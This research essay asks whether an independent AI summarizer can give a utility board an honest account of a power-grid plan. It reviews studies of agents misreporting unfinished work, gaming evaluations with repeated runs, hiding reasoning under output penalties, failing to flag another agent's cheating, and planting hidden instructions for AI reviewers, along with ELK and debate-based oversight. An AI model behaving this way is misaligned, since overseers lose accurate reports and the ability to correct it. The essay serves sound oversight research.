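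But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. The remaining gaps may also have been harder to notice, since the main agent now had to know what its helpers had skipped. More capable models were no more honest about the gaps they left than weaker models from the same company.

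In both conditions, the agent that ran the review also wrote the report. The subagents did part of the reading but didn't write any of the report, so the result isn't evidence against having a separate AI write the summary.

### What models admit when someone asks

Greenblatt coined "apparent-success-seeking" after months of giving long, hard tasks to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early and said they had finished. Their reports listed everything they had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out what they had not done. The models tended to skip the trickier parts, where it was hard to tell at a glance whether the work was done. He tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded them for skipping parts they might clearly fail, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them.

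In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to async, a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new ones. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it said it hadn't.

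Greenblatt reports that a model asked outright whether it had completed its instructions usually admitted at once that it had not. One model ran a script to set up some computers, saw it fail, and reported that the job was done, but when Greenblatt asked, it knew about the failure. These answers suggest that the models knew what had happened and could say so, which is strong evidence that they were not simply unable to report accurately. The answers are weaker evidence of what a model had in mind while it was writing, because it may have worked out the answer by rereading its transcript. Greenblatt leaves open whether the knowledge was available to it earlier.

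The question didn't have to be specific. A model that had displayed a badly flawed dataset without comment identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. So the utility's board might learn about the hospital without knowing to ask about hospitals, if the planner had noticed the danger. But a model sometimes takes such a question as a hint and looks for a problem that doesn't exist.

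Making the question part of the task worked less well. Greenblatt let the model stop only after it wrote that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist, and it sometimes wrote this when it was false. The models seem to have been more honest when an admission had no consequences for them than when saying yes would let them finish. If that holds for planners, requiring a line in the summary such as "no hospital loses its backup supply" would be less useful than asking the planner the same question afterwards.

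These are one researcher's impressions, mostly of two models from one company, and he says he uses AI on harder and less checkable work than most people do. In April he gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He expected it to last longest on work that even experts find hard to judge.

Research is work of that kind, and Owen and Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern there in October (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method that would beat an existing one. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method, and Fable's achieved none. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a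 good score by chance more likely, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described the reruns in its working text as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both described their methods at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. Both could have passed a test that looks only for false statements, but they would have misled a reader deciding whether to fund either method. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

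### From finished work to future plans

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reports of work that an agent has already done. Those reports can be checked against logs, for example to see whether the agent opened a file, but there is no log yet of a power cut due next March. The claim that planners shade summaries of their plans in the same way is an inference from this evidence.

A plan summary usually includes a claim about how the planner prepared the plan, such as "we checked all planned outages for conflicts". This is a report of finished work, and OverclaimBench bears directly on such reports. In its software-team scenario, the agent has to produce a kind of plan, saying which jobs the team should take on and what the main risks are. One of the planted defects is a scheduling conflict that nobody can resolve, similar to two outages that must not overlap. The benchmark recorded whether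 the agent reported that conflict and whether it was honest about how much it had read, but not whether it had noticed the conflict and chosen not to mention it.

A file-review benchmark is weaker evidence of how a planner would describe its plan's consequences. An agent that skipped a file has the evidence in its own log, but a planner may never have worked out what its plan would do to the hospital. A planner may also have more reason to stay silent, because admitting a danger may get the whole plan rejected, while admitting unfinished work usually means doing more of it. On the other hand, a planner would have less to gain from a flattering summary if its developer simulated the plans and rewarded their results, and the benchmark doesn't measure which incentive would be stronger.

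According to Smyth and colleagues, SPADE-Bench (Bu and colleagues, 2026) compares the plan an agent declares with the actions it then takes, but deliberately puts the agent under pressure and uses simulated tools. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. In 11.5% of these the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, and in 10.3% it reported actions it had never taken. People post about what annoys them, so these figures are not failure rates. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the failures they rated most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

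Both studies concern agents that say one thing and do another. The grid planner might carry out all 10,000 actions exactly as written and still have misled the board about what the plan would do. To test for this, a researcher could give a planner a plan with a known danger, ask a neutral question to confirm that it has recognised the danger, and then compare the summaries it writes with and without a reward for approval.

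## What a separate summarizer removes, and what still gets through

The argument for a separate summarizer has three premises: AI systems slant their accounts because they gain when the reviewer approves, a separate writer doesn't gain from approval, and that writer can learn from the plan itself what the reviewer needs to know. If all three hold, a board that reads an independent summary of the grid plan will decide better than one that reads the planner's own. Each premise is roughly right but depends on conditions a utility could easily fail to meet.

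### Shading without a stake in the plan

The best support for the first premise is the experiment in which Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being right instead of looking right, after which it misled people far less often. But a planner may also overclaim from habit, and a separate summarizer can have the same habit. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested were reviewing billing code or proofs they had not written, and had no stake in whether these passed, yet when they left files unread, they usually misled the user about it. Similarly, a summarizer working through 10,000 switching actions has no reason to make the plan look good, but it may overstate how carefully it read the plan.

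This fault does less damage than the planner's. A planner trying to get its plan approved leaves out the facts that count against it, so the hospital is one of the first things it omits. When a summarizer skims, it leaves out whatever it happened to skip, and a second summarizer may not skip the same actions. The software that runs the summarizer can also record which actions it opened and print the count next to the summary, so the utility doesn't have to ask the summarizer how much it read. That record won't show whether the summarizer considered the two outages together.

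The second premise could fail if models favour work by their own kind, since a utility may well buy its planner and summarizer from the same company. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared AI judges' verdicts on web-browsing agents with human experts' verdicts. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failed attempts 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failed attempts at the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's 7.9 points less often. Only three of the 14 comparisons reached statistical significance, and Li concludes that the preference may be modest or absent.

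### When the planner still gains from the summary

The planner may still benefit from approval even if the summarizer does not. Suppose the utility rewards the planner whenever the board approves a plan, and the board reads only the independent summary. The planner still produces everything the summarizer reads, so it can learn to produce plans and notes that lead an honest summarizer to write a favourable account.

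A developer who wants to keep a model's chain of thought informative may penalise bad behaviour only in the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2025 paper accepted for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, shows through experiments on reasoning models that this penalty can still change the reasoning in two ways. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the model writes its output after its reasoning, and safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning.

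Using one model (the Mind) to reason and another (the Face) to write, as in Kokotajlo's Mind and Face design, closes the first route. The second stays open because the Face reads what the Mind wrote, and the Mind still gets more reward when the Face's output avoids the penalty. Reward targeting is meant to close this route by changing the training update so that the penalty on the output no longer affects the reasoning.

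They tested both changes in three environments. In each, the model earned reward for completing a task and lost reward if its output showed a particular behaviour. They then ran the same check on the reasoning, which they never penalised, to see whether the behaviour had disappeared there too.

In the first environment, Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer that it could find reliably only by reading the script that checked answers. The penalty applied to outputs that mentioned reading the script. The model kept submitting correct answers, but its reasoning mentioned the script less often. Using separate models and reward targeting together eliminated this drop completely, and the model still earned a high reward.

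In the second task, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and lost reward for writing the expanded derivative in its output. The expanded derivative then disappeared from its reasoning too. The two changes together brought most of it back without reducing reward. The researchers accept that the model hid nothing, since it had found another way to do the algebra. The result shows that a penalty on the output can change how a model reasons, which is a weaker finding than concealment.

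In the third environment, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had set at random. A hint gave the answer away, and the model lost reward for mentioning it. The model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. Either change alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the reward. With both changes, the hint was about as visible as in a model trained with no penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. The paper's abstract says the changes make reasoning easier to monitor without reducing performance, which fits only two of the three environments.

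*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, used a single task. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the model could have learned tricks specific to that task, and that the cheat was so easy that it probably needed little or no reasoning. The two added environments partly answer the first point. The second still matters for the grid, because a planner may need a lot of visible reasoning to schedule 10,000 actions. The researchers say their results don't contradict earlier work in which models did not obscure reasoning that they needed for the task.

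How the utility rewards the planner matters more than how many models it uses. Giving the summarizer its own weights is not enough if the planner's reward still depends on what the board thinks after reading the summary. The utility could instead score the plans in a simulation of the grid. Even a utility that trains no models can recreate the problem by trying several planners and keeping the one whose plans the board approves most often.

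### When the summarizer believes the planner

The third premise, that a separate writer can learn what it needs from the plan, is the weakest. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes using one copy of an AI to review another's work. When he told the reviewer to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions, it described fairly simple cases reasonably well. On harder projects, the working AI's write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer that it had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. If the reviewer noticed a missing piece, the working AI might call it a documented limitation or leave it for future work, and the reviewer often accepted the excuse.

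The reviewers' ratings were also a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which the AI cheated accomplished less but looked better. This would matter most to a board that chooses among several plans by their summaries, since it would tend to pick one that its planner had oversold. Reviewers also missed more cheating when nobody told them what kind to look for. When an AI launched its own reviewer, its instructions sometimes led to a much gentler review. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to the same learned tendency to play down problems.

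In one case, a model failed to point out cheating by another agent. Greenblatt had several agents work in parallel on raising a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatantly cheating. The merging model's description contained enough detail for a careful reader to work this out, but didn't mention the cheating explicitly, so Greenblatt wasted time having the model combine and tune the approaches. When he asked about cheating, it immediately replied that it knew. A separate summarizer might similarly list both hospital outages on page three without noting that they overlap.

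Reviewers still helped, though the evidence is one researcher's impressions. Greenblatt estimates that reviews and instructions tailored to the problem fixed about 80% of one aspect of the overselling and about 50% of another, but he had to use his own judgement to tailor them. Reviewers also seemed worse at judging a project when the system running it was already using regular reviews to decide what to do next, perhaps because the work had adapted to being reviewed.

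Controlled studies of research papers written by AI agents support part of it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked an AI auditor whether AI-run research projects contained flaws such as training a model on its test data. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed. With only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. With the code and logs as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. It caught 78% of the flawed projects, up from 47%, though it also flagged 30% of the sound ones. The auditor had the paper in both conditions, so the experiment shows the value of reading the underlying work but not whether reading the paper made the auditor less accurate.

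Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, collected 117 papers by three AI agents. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave the best agent's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average human submission to a leading conference (5.42). When other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the agents' average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points, though part of the drop may come from the change of reviewers. Zhang and colleagues then checked the papers by hand and found results that didn't match the underlying files in 5% of the papers by the agent Codex and 77% of those by Kimi Code. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains that a reviewer that sees only the manuscript would miss such mismatches because it has nothing to compare the text with.

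In the best direct test of whether a write-up misleads the reader, Li had AI judges assess AI agents' attempts to fix software bugs, and randomly showed or withheld the agent's final message. The judges were no more likely to accept a failed fix when they saw the message. Greenblatt's reviewers may have been easier to mislead because they were reading long accounts of large projects rather than a short message about one bug. Still, Li's result is a reason to doubt that hiding the planner's write-up would solve most of the problem.

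The work itself can also mislead a reader. In Li's main experiment, the judges saw the proposed fix without any message from the agent, and they still accepted many fixes that failed the project's tests. For the typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66%. On the same tasks, the judges tended to accept more of the failures from more capable agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Some of these fixes may have been correct and the tests too strict. Another model, which could see the official solution, disputed the test result for 23% of the failures that at least two judges had accepted, but adjusting for such disputes barely changed the link with capability. If planners follow the same pattern, a better planner will make fewer mistakes, but a separate reader will find the remaining ones harder to spot.

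*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) suggests why. In the study, AI judges tried to tell real successes from false ones in customer-service tasks. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random real success above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five models and many prompts, the best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving it the full task specification didn't help (0.632). The judges treated long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign that the agent had done the job, whether or not those actions had changed anything. These judges are no longer among the best models, but a plan with 10,000 actions would look very thorough to a reader with the same habit.

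### What the summarizer should read

Besides the plan and the network map, the summarizer should read the raw output of any simulations. It is less clear what to do with the planner's own account. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes an arrangement for scientific papers that would also suit plans. Authors would submit their code, their data and a short list of claims, each linked to the script meant to support it. The journal or conference would have an AI system run the code and write the account that reviewers read. The authors could correct the code or the list, which would trigger a new run, but they couldn't edit the account.

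Chen's example is a system for scheduling network traffic. Its authors claim that it reduces delays, preserves the flow of data when the network loses packets, and works on real 5G networks. In the generated account, the first claim is supported for the artificial data they used, the second is partly supported because a comparison run had failed, and the third is unsupported because the submission contains no test on a real network. The AI receives the list of claims because code doesn't reveal what its authors were trying to show, and without the list the AI might invent a purpose for the code. Chen's paper is a proposal and reports no trial.

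The utility could adapt this by having the summarizer work in two passes. In the first, it would draft a summary from the plan, the map and the simulations, without seeing anything the planner wrote to explain or defend the plan. In the second, it would receive a bare list of the planner's claims and mark each one as supported, partly supported or unsupported. For example, it could check the claim "No hospital loses its backup supply" against the map. The second pass is useful because the planner may have information that the plan doesn't show, such as why two outages are scheduled for the same week. If the planner's reasoning is available, it also belongs in the second pass, because it may show that the planner noticed the overlap but may also contain excuses for it.

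The planner should have no part in writing the summarizer's instructions, given what Greenblatt saw when AIs launched their own reviewers. The instructions should name the kinds of danger to look for, because his reviewers did better with specific targets. Chen also warns about hidden instructions, which some researchers have planted in their papers to sway AI reviewers. A planner could do the same in the comments attached to its switching actions, so the summarizer should report on any text inside the plan and never follow it as an instruction.

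The summarizer also needs to be told what the board cares about. Li had four AI judges compare two customer-service agents on retail tasks. GPT-4o left the shop's database in the right state 9.0 percentage points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, rated GPT-4o as 17.8 points more successful. Li traces the reversal to the shop's rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule constantly, and GPT-6 Sol marked it down, but the official score didn't count these violations. A developer who cared only about completed orders and relied on GPT-6 Sol would have chosen the worse agent. The judge had no stake in either agent, but it applied a standard that the developer might not share. The utility could reduce this risk by giving the summarizer the board's past decisions and the reasons for them.

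### Planning and explaining as separate skills

A separate summarizer has no motive to mislead. It may also explain the plan better, because no single model has to be good at both planning and explaining.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, showed that improving one of these two skills can weaken the other. At OpenAI, they trained a language model on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its answers improved, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

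To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues train the model, called the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its solution, but the solution must be correct when the prover plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. The researchers add the new solutions to the training data, train a fresh verifier and repeat. The verifier becomes harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions in which a weak reader can tell right from wrong.

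People took no part in this training, but they also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge as the rounds went on. By the end they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, and the prover solved more problems than that model had. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that the extreme sizes would have worked with better settings. If the pattern is real, a utility that trains a summarizer against an AI stand-in for the board should choose a stand-in noticeably weaker than the summarizer.

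The readable prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct, a loss called the legibility tax. Because of this tax, a grid planner that had to write for the board might choose schedules that are easy to explain over schedules that save more money. But Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested letting one model solve the problem and training a second to turn its working into something readable.

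In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A separate translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it. A rewrite is faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and any faithful rewrite earns more reward than any unfaithful one. In a sneaky role, the translator is given the true answer and rewarded for a convincing argument that ends in a different one.

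Let s(x) be the solver's solution to problem x, τ(s(x)) the translator's version, and v(x, z) the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 to 1. Completeness requires v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1 whenever the translated answer is correct. Soundness requires v(x, z) = 0 for every z with a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues also required the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee drop that requirement, so their definition covers a solver that sometimes fails.

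Their theorem concerns a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translator then responds as well as it can. The game is at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, exactly when the translator is faithful and both completeness and soundness hold. An equilibrium must be complete because a perfect verifier is possible, so the verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives. It must be sound because if some wrong solution could still fool the verifier, the sneaky translator would get a higher reward by switching to it. And the faithful translator must preserve the solver's answer, because if it had changed the answer, it would get a higher reward by changing it back. The theorem applies to ideal players and doesn't guarantee that training real models will reach this equilibrium.

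Kim and Lee tested the method on the same kind of arithmetic. Before training, their model answered 9.6% of the test problems correctly. The trained solver reached 57.0% alone and 56.9% with its translator, so translation barely reduced accuracy. A single model that they trained to be both correct and checkable, following Kirchner and colleagues, reached only 22.3%.

That gap of about 35 points may overstate what the split achieves. The single model had to write its proof without first working through the problem, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another major cause of its poor result. The models were also small and old. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which was released in 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

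The evidence that the translations were faithful and readable is thin as well. The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, but Kim and Lee measured nothing else about faithfulness. A translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument that ended in the same number and still get a perfect score. No human readers judged the translations. Kim and Lee observed only that they generally became shorter and more structured during training.

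A translator of this kind also differs from the board's summarizer because it has to preserve the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, and leave the verifier to reject it. If the planner concludes that the grid plan is safe, a faithful translator would present the plan as safe, despite what it would do to the hospital. The board needs a summarizer that reports the plan's contents faithfully but can contradict the planner's conclusion. Training also relied on thousands of problems with known answers, and the utility has no such collection of plans.

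The division of labour may carry over. The utility can have the planner look only for the best schedule, and train another model to explain schedules to accountants. This would help with relative incapacity, which a better writer can overcome. But while every school arithmetic problem has a short solution that a person can check, some plans may have no account that is both short enough for the board to read and complete enough to show the danger.

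## Why some plans may defeat every honest summarizer

A long plan doesn't always need a long summary. Suppose the board cares only about the answers to 200 independent yes-or-no questions about the grid plan, such as whether a particular hospital keeps its backup supply all year. Those answers could combine in 2²⁰⁰ ways, a number with 61 digits, but a list of the 200 answers fits on one page.

### Finding the danger

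Finding the facts can be much harder than stating them. If any pair of the plan's 10,000 switching actions could be dangerous, the summarizer has 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs to search. Once it has found the pair that endangers the hospital, it can identify that pair with 26 yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁶ is about 67 million. That much information fits in one sentence, and more space wouldn't help a summarizer that hasn't found the pair.

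A program that tested 1,000 pairs a second would get through all of them in about 14 hours. But some dangers might arise only when three actions coincide, and the plan contains about 167 billion triples, which would take more than five years to test at that speed. Sets of four would take about 13,000 years. An honest summarizer that searched this way would have to stop before it finished and report what it had found by then.

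Nobody has to search this way, though. The plan is a single sequence of actions, so software can step through it in order and check after each action whether every hospital still has a backup. With 20 hospitals, this takes 200,000 checks. Because the software tests for the consequence and ignores the combinations of actions that might produce it, it would catch the danger whether two actions caused it or twelve.

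This only works if somebody has listed the consequences to look for and the software models the grid correctly. It also gets harder once the board asks how the plan would cope with unexpected failures. Suppose the grid has 5,000 components that might fail. Testing every single failure after every action takes 50 million runs, and testing every pair of failures takes about 125 billion. Engineers can cut these numbers by skipping failures that are unlikely to matter, but in an unfamiliar plan they may misjudge which ones those are. The discovery argument is therefore weak for the hospital, which a standard test would protect, and stronger for dangers that appear only when something unplanned happens.

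### Eliciting latent knowledge

A planner may also have worked out the danger, in some sense, even though no summarizer could report it. This can happen when there is an ontology mismatch, where the planner represents the world in concepts that the board has no equivalent for.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes in recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the best-looking footage might come from a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor must account for the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict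 what the camera would show afterwards. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a model uses but doesn't report.

To extract this knowledge, the developer adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases they understand well enough to be sure of the answer, and then have to hope it also answers correctly in cases they don't understand.

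Training might produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while people think of a diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and gives the matching description.

But training might instead produce a human simulator, which uses the predicted footage to work out what a person would believe after watching it. In the training cases that person is right, so the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ when the camera misleads. If a thief has taken the diamond and left the camera showing an old picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who labelled the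 training cases made mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, because its answers would match their mistaken labels.

A human simulator needn't intend to deceive anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that its fault is structural, because it draws its own conclusions from the footage when it should read the answer from the predictor. It learned from questions that people could already answer, so it never became able to answer harder ones. If the predictor is large and its concepts are unfamiliar, reasoning like a person may also be much simpler to learn than translating the predictor's concepts.

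The utility could produce such a summarizer by training it on old plans that its engineers understood completely. It might learn to write whatever a competent engineer would write after seeing the control room's forecasts. Its summaries of ordinary plans would be excellent. But if a plan contained 300 actions that together changed how the grid responds to a sudden fault, the summarizer would not mention that change, because the engineer wouldn't either. The omission would come from incapacity rather than dishonesty, since its training never rewarded it for winning approval.

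In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu did this work, offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and give a counterexample to each main approach. One approach would penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world has changed only slightly. For example, a robber might hide the theft behind a screen showing the untouched room, putting the screen up a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator, which reported the first nine thefts, now reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator gives much the same answer as before. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its information as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but reverses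 a fact, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

Such counterexamples prove only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject any method that fails in a case they can coherently describe, however unlikely, and they leave open which reporter training would actually find. Their predictor learned from camera footage, whereas a planner built on a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and probably shares most of the board's concepts of hospitals and power cuts. There is less reason to expect shared concepts in anything it learned later from simulated grids, without human descriptions.

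Even a perfect direct translator can use only the concepts people have, so it cannot translate the 300-action pattern if engineers have no concept that matches it.

### Errors that nobody can locate

The summarizer could also pass on the planner's argument that the plan is safe and let the board check it. The argument may be far too long to check in full, and AI safety researchers have proposed debate to get around this. Two AIs defend opposite answers to a question. One breaks its case into smaller claims, the other disputes one of them, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge without reading the rest of the argument.

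*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials of this method with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest debater doesn't know which step is bad, and the argument has so many steps that a few random checks will probably miss it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

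Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is vastly harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that no prime factor lies below some number X and none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range into smaller pieces. Nearly all the pieces contain no factor, so a judge who checks one will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

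The debaters could build similar arguments for every physics question that Barnes and Christiano studied, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After doing this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that a false conclusion is easy to support.

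A long honest argument can look the same to a judge. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to all be right and the judge is 99% sure of each, the chance that they all are is 37%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments in which the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in the final claims, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

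They also noticed that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in a claim far more often than they can write a reasonably short proof of it that a layperson could check. Experts rely on concepts they trust from experience, and an argument without those concepts can be enormously longer. AI systems may have the same difficulty. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI may be unable to produce a version of a computation that people can judge because it would be too long, even when the version that another AI can judge is quite short.

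Suppose the grid planner supplies a 5,000-step argument that no hospital will lose its backup. The summarizer has seen many similar arguments, most of which had a gap. It strongly suspects that this one does too, but it can't find the gap. It can honestly tell the board that the argument probably contains an error, but an overcautious summarizer would write the same about a sound plan.

An honest party can sometimes get around this problem by ignoring the bad argument and making a better one. For RSA-2048, it can present the quick test and a proof that the test works. Barnes and Christiano don't expect that example to cause trouble in a real debate, and they suggest that the judge might be persuaded by how much easier the honest proof is to check. Similarly, a summarizer that distrusts the 5,000 steps could run the plan through a simulator. This approach fails only when the summarizer has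 no independent way to find the answer, or when it has one that the board has no reason to trust.

### What prover-estimator debate recovers

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error. The main theorem in an early version was wrong because of how it defined stability, which is explained below. Three researchers who later joined the project found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

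One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim, states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judgement decides the outcome. In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to the error in the estimator's probability, and the prover loses if it guesses the wrong direction.

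Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. To earn much, the prover would have to know where the estimator was wrong, but it can't locate the flaw either.

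The soundness half of the theorem covers any strategy the prover might use. Let p be the proportion of questions that the prover answers correctly, d the number of rounds of splitting, and ρ a measure of how fragile the argument is. An estimator with enough computing power can limit the prover's average reward to p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator does more work. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than one that is always right.

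Completeness, the guarantee that an honest prover can win, needs two assumptions. One is provability, meaning the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument. The other is stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that these errors change the conclusion is always at most ρ × ε. When both assumptions hold, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.

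Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. In this case ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

The claim that a hospital is safe all year is much more fragile, because the hospital must be safe after every one of the 10,000 actions and a single mistake makes the claim false. Suppose the prover splits the year's actions in half, then splits one of the halves, and so on, reaching a single action after 14 splits. Each split has a ρ of 2, because the claim about the whole fails if the claim about either half does. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is then 1/2¹⁵, or about one part in 33,000, and η must be smaller than that for the reward to provide any evidence about honesty. The theorem's bound on the estimator's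 work grows with 1/η², which here is more than a billion. Checking all 10,000 actions would take less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise to reduce the work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each split, and here both are 2.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's claim even when it is true. It would protect a review board from an obfuscated case for a dangerous plan, but the board might also turn down safe plans that the planner could defend only with fragile arguments. Plans with more slack would do better. If every hospital had five independent power supplies, the case for its safety would survive a mistake about any one of them, but the board would be paying for extra copper cable to make the plan easier to check.

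### Telling the board only what it cares about

The board may not need to understand the difficult part of the plan after all. It cares about whether people have power and what that costs, and switching patterns matter to it only when they affect those things. If the plan does something people can't understand, this harms them only through effects they care about, so perhaps the summary can report those effects and leave out the rest.

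This works well for the hospital. A reader can understand "The hospital will have no backup power on 14 March" without knowing anything about switches. It also works well for the 300 actions that have no name. Suppose they raise the chance of a city-wide blackout this year from 1% to 3%, such a blackout would cost $200 million, and the plan saves $3 million. The added risk costs 0.02 × $200 million = $4 million on average, more than the plan saves. A board of accountants could easily follow this calculation. A warning that the grid "becomes more fragile in March" fails because it is vague, and a better summarizer could replace it with the two percentages.

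That removes most of the difficulty of putting strange facts into words, but someone still has to estimate the 3% risk. Doing so may require the enormous search over failures, and the board has to believe the estimate. If the figure comes from a pattern that the planner learned from experience, and the summarizer can't justify it in steps an engineer would accept, the board has to weigh an unexplained number against savings it can verify from the budget.

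The board's list of consequences may also be incomplete. It might include hospitals but omit people who use breathing machines at home. And a plan can affect the instruments people use to notice harm. If the maintenance work disconnected some of the meters that record outages, the forecast of recorded outages would look excellent for the same reason that the footage of the missing diamond did. A summarizer that worked like the human simulator would then report that the outlook was good.

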